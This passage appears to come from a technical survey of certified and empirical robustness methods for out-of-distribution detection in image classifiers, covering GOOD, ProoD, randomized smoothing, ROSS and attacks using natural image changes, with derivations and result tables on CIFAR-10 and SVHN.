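$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} \text{confidence}(x') \;\leq\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk} = 0$$

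With ten classes and every $u_{kl}$ for $l \neq k$ equal to 1, the bound is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.37) ≈ 0.23. GOOD guaranteed a similar bound on a photograph of a chimpanzee, with confidence below 22.7% for every perturbation of up to 0.01.

Early in training, the bound $u$ on the largest difference can be very large, so the loss on an outlier is $\log(u^2/2 + 1)$. A bound of 1,000 then adds about 13 to the loss, compared with 500,000 without the logarithm. Training also raises the perturbation budget gradually from zero.

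Low confidence cannot be guaranteed on every auxiliary outlier without also lowering confidence on ID images, because 80 Million Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. GOOD can therefore apply the confidence bound to only the easier outliers in each batch and use the ordinary loss for the rest. The reported results use CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers.

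| Share of outliers trained with the bound | Accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0.000 |
| 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The guarantees are much stronger on easier problems. With SVHN as the ID data, CIFAR-10 as the outliers and a budget of 0.03, the fully trained version had an AUROC of 0.997 on clean images and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981.

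GOOD loses accuracy mainly because of its architecture. IBP requires a fairly shallow network, which reaches 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, while a standard ResNet-18 reaches 95.0%. The same network trained with GOOD reaches about 90–91%, so the bound itself has almost no effect on accuracy. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%. Certifying ID images reduces accuracy more, and an earlier IBP classifier that guaranteed its labels on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had an accuracy of 71.2%.

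### ProoD and the discriminator bound

ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, avoids this cost by certifying a separate, small network. A five-layer discriminator estimates the probability $d(x)$ that an input is ID, and an ordinary classifier of any depth estimates the class probabilities $p(k \mid x)$. ProoD combines them in the form of the ideal exposed classifier:

$$q_k(x) = d(x)\,p(k \mid x) + \big(1 - d(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

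In the worst case, the attacker controls the ordinary classifier completely and drives $p(k \mid x)$ to 1. Substituting this value gives

$$q_k(x) \leq d(x) + \frac{1 - d(x)}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,d(x) + \frac{1}{K}$$

The right side rises with $d$, so an upper bound on the discriminator's output within the budget also bounds the confidence:

$$\max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} q_k(x') \leq \frac{K-1}{K} \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} d(x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

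With ten classes and a discriminator bound of 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. As with the ideal exposed classifier, attaching a discriminator doesn't change the most likely class, so accuracy stays the same.

The discriminator's training loss uses its actual output on ID images and its IBP upper bound on outliers. The loss weights the two parts equally, as if half of all inputs were outliers, which makes $d$ low even for many ID images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's logit, which multiplies the odds of being ID by $e^\Delta$. This improves clean detection but weakens the guarantee. With $\Delta = 3$, an upper bound of 0.2 on $d$ becomes 0.83, and the confidence bound rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

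ProoD also prevents overconfidence far from the training data. Every weight in the discriminator's last layer is negative, and the ReLU activations it receives can't be negative. If any of these activations keeps growing as the input moves away, the logit falls towards minus infinity, so $d$ approaches zero and the confidence approaches $1/K$. The proof doesn't cover directions where no activation grows, but a search over 100 adversarially chosen directions found none where the discriminator stayed confident.

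The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01 and OpenImages pictures as auxiliary outliers. GOOD applies its bound to 80% of these outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, guaranteed | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | SVHN, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.911 | below 0.01 | 0 | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
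| GOOD | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD performs nearly as well as plain outlier exposure on clean images. It also guarantees a minimum performance under attack, which is close to the performance measured under attack. This minimum is modest, though, and on CIFAR-100 it is slightly below what random scores would achieve under any attack.

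At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the guarantee is almost empty, because the confidence bounds of nearly all outliers lie above that threshold. ProoD's guaranteed FPR@95 is 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on SVHN. The attacks raised the measured FPR to within 0.2 percentage points of these figures, so loose IBP bounds do not explain them.

ProoD's guaranteed AUROC varies widely on other ID data. It is only 0.173 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. With high-resolution ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal as the ID data, it is 0.575 for flowers as the outliers and 0.674 for aircraft.

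Despite its guarantee, ProoD can be less robust than ACET to known attacks. When both methods used 80 Million Tiny Images, attacks reduced ProoD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers to 0.439, while the same kinds of attack reduced ACET's only to 0.805. ACET may be more robust, or a better attack may reduce its AUROC further. A stronger verification method could settle this by raising the lower bound for ACET. Meinke and colleagues mention one attempt that produced guarantees for ACET models, but these were weaker than GOOD's.

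### Smoothing with random noise

Randomized smoothing provides a proof without restricting the architecture. It replaces a classifier's output $F(x)$ with the average $G(x)$ over many copies of $x$ with added Gaussian noise. Averaging limits how quickly the output can change. Franco and colleagues show that its slope is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so that

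$$\max_k G_k(x + \delta) \leq \max_k G_k(x) + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

Their theorem covers only inputs with more than 50% confidence, but the slope bound in its proof also applies to less confident outliers, which matter more for detection. For example, if the smoothed confidence is 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.1 can raise the confidence to at most 0.52.

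This budget limits the length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Changing every value of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.55, for which the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative. But a length of 0.1 allows a single value to change by 25 levels, which ProoD's budget excludes.

The proof applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the guarantee needs many samples and holds only with high probability. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), which uses a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classification, reports that the guarantee requires many thousand predictions.

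DISTRO, the full method of Franco and colleagues, puts a one-step diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier and adds a discriminator like ProoD's. The denoiser is meant to resist attacks on ID images, and the discriminator provides the guarantee for a pixel budget. Franco and colleagues report that the average of all their detection metrics improved by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100, but this average doesn't show how much the guarantee itself improved.

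A newer smoothing method gives up the proof in exchange for speed. ROSS, which Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, apply to existing post-hoc scores, uses only 25 noisy copies of each input. It calculates the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $s$, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

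$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(t, m) + \max(0, m - t)\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\Big)$$

where $t$ is the median score that 95% of ID inputs exceed and $\lambda = 0.05$ is a weight. Suppose $t = 0.5$ and $m = 0.8$. If the scores vary little, with $s = 0.01$, the final score is 2.3. With $s = 0.1$, it is 0.95. Inputs with a median below $t$ get no bonus, because some far-OOD images have scores that are low but very stable.

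The table shows how the noise affects CIFAR-10 results when ROSS uses GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities. The attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the AUROCs are averages over six outlier sets.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean | ID attacked | Outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.549 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.569 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.558 | 0.505 |

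Stoica and colleagues choose $\sigma = 0.1$ and describe the loss on clean images as minimal, but FPR@95 on those images rises from 32.2% at the lowest noise level to 45.8%. The gain under attack is large. Without ROSS, GEN's AUROC with attacked outliers is 0.035.

ROSS has no proven robustness bound, and Stoica and colleagues claim only "empirical resistance" for it. Their main attacks target the underlying score instead of the ROSS score. They also attacked ROSS itself, using five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, and found that this attack was slightly weaker. Given what happened to ACET and ATOM, one small test is little evidence of robustness.

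A bound could be proved for part of the method. With unlimited samples, a perturbation of length $r$ can't raise the median above the score's $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ quantile when noise is added to the original input. For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $r = 0.1$, this is the 84th percentile. But an attack at 8/255 can have a length of 1.74, which puts the quantile too close to 100% to estimate with any realistic number of samples. The stability bonus would need its own bound.

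### Changes that the certificates don't cover

GOOD and ProoD provide certificates only for outliers, so an attacker can still get a real stop sign rejected. The previous section discusses the dispute over whether such attacks on ID images count as failures. Certificates for ID images exist for the related task of detecting adversarial examples. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably refuses every adversarial example within a limit on the perturbation's total length, but also refuses some clean images. It also describes an older method with the opposite guarantee, that every flagged image is adversarial, though this method misses some attacks.

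Even a valid certificate may not cover the errors that matter to the user. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that keeps learning from its inputs and has a certified false-alarm rate on ID inputs. When an attacker moved outliers three-quarters of the way towards their nearest ID examples in feature space, the false-alarm rate stayed low, at 4.5%, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

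The perturbation budgets are also small. GOOD and ProoD train on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, the same ProoD model's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers falls from 0.461 to 0.392, a slow decline from an already low value. Both methods need auxiliary outliers. Each proof covers only small perturbations of a given image, so it doesn't guarantee that a new kind of outlier will get a low score even before it is perturbed.

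Natural changes to an image can be far larger than any pixel budget. For example, photographing a house number at an angle changes almost every pixel but not the number itself. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* tests detectors against such changes by searching for the version of an outlier that a detector scores as most ID-like. One search covers affine changes (rotation, shift, scale and shear), another covers colour changes (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue), and a third covers new house numbers from a generative adversarial network trained on SVHN.

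These searches have many local optima, so the method samples images from a distribution that gives more weight to low outlier scores and keeps the image with the lowest score. It uses only the detector's score, not its gradients. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the outliers.

| Detector | Clean | Pixel budget | Affine | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
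| GOOD | 0.943 | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| Plain outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

GOOD has certified robustness to small pixel changes, but plain outlier exposure does better against all three kinds of larger change. CSI, which uses no outliers and no adversarial training, has the highest AUROC on all three. Robustness to small pixel changes evidently doesn't extend to changes in rotation or lighting. The study didn't test ProoD, which is better than GOOD at detection on clean inputs.

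Like the results of any attack, these figures are only upper limits on the detectors' robustness. ATOM's 0.992 suggests that the pixel-budget search was weak, since attacks by Meinke and colleagues reduced ATOM's AUROC on SVHN from 0.996 to 0.086. A certificate for natural changes would have to bound the detector's output over a range of angles or brightness settings instead of a range of pixel values. That may be feasible for the colour and affine changes, which have only four or five parameters. A proof for generated outliers would cover only the images the generator can produce.
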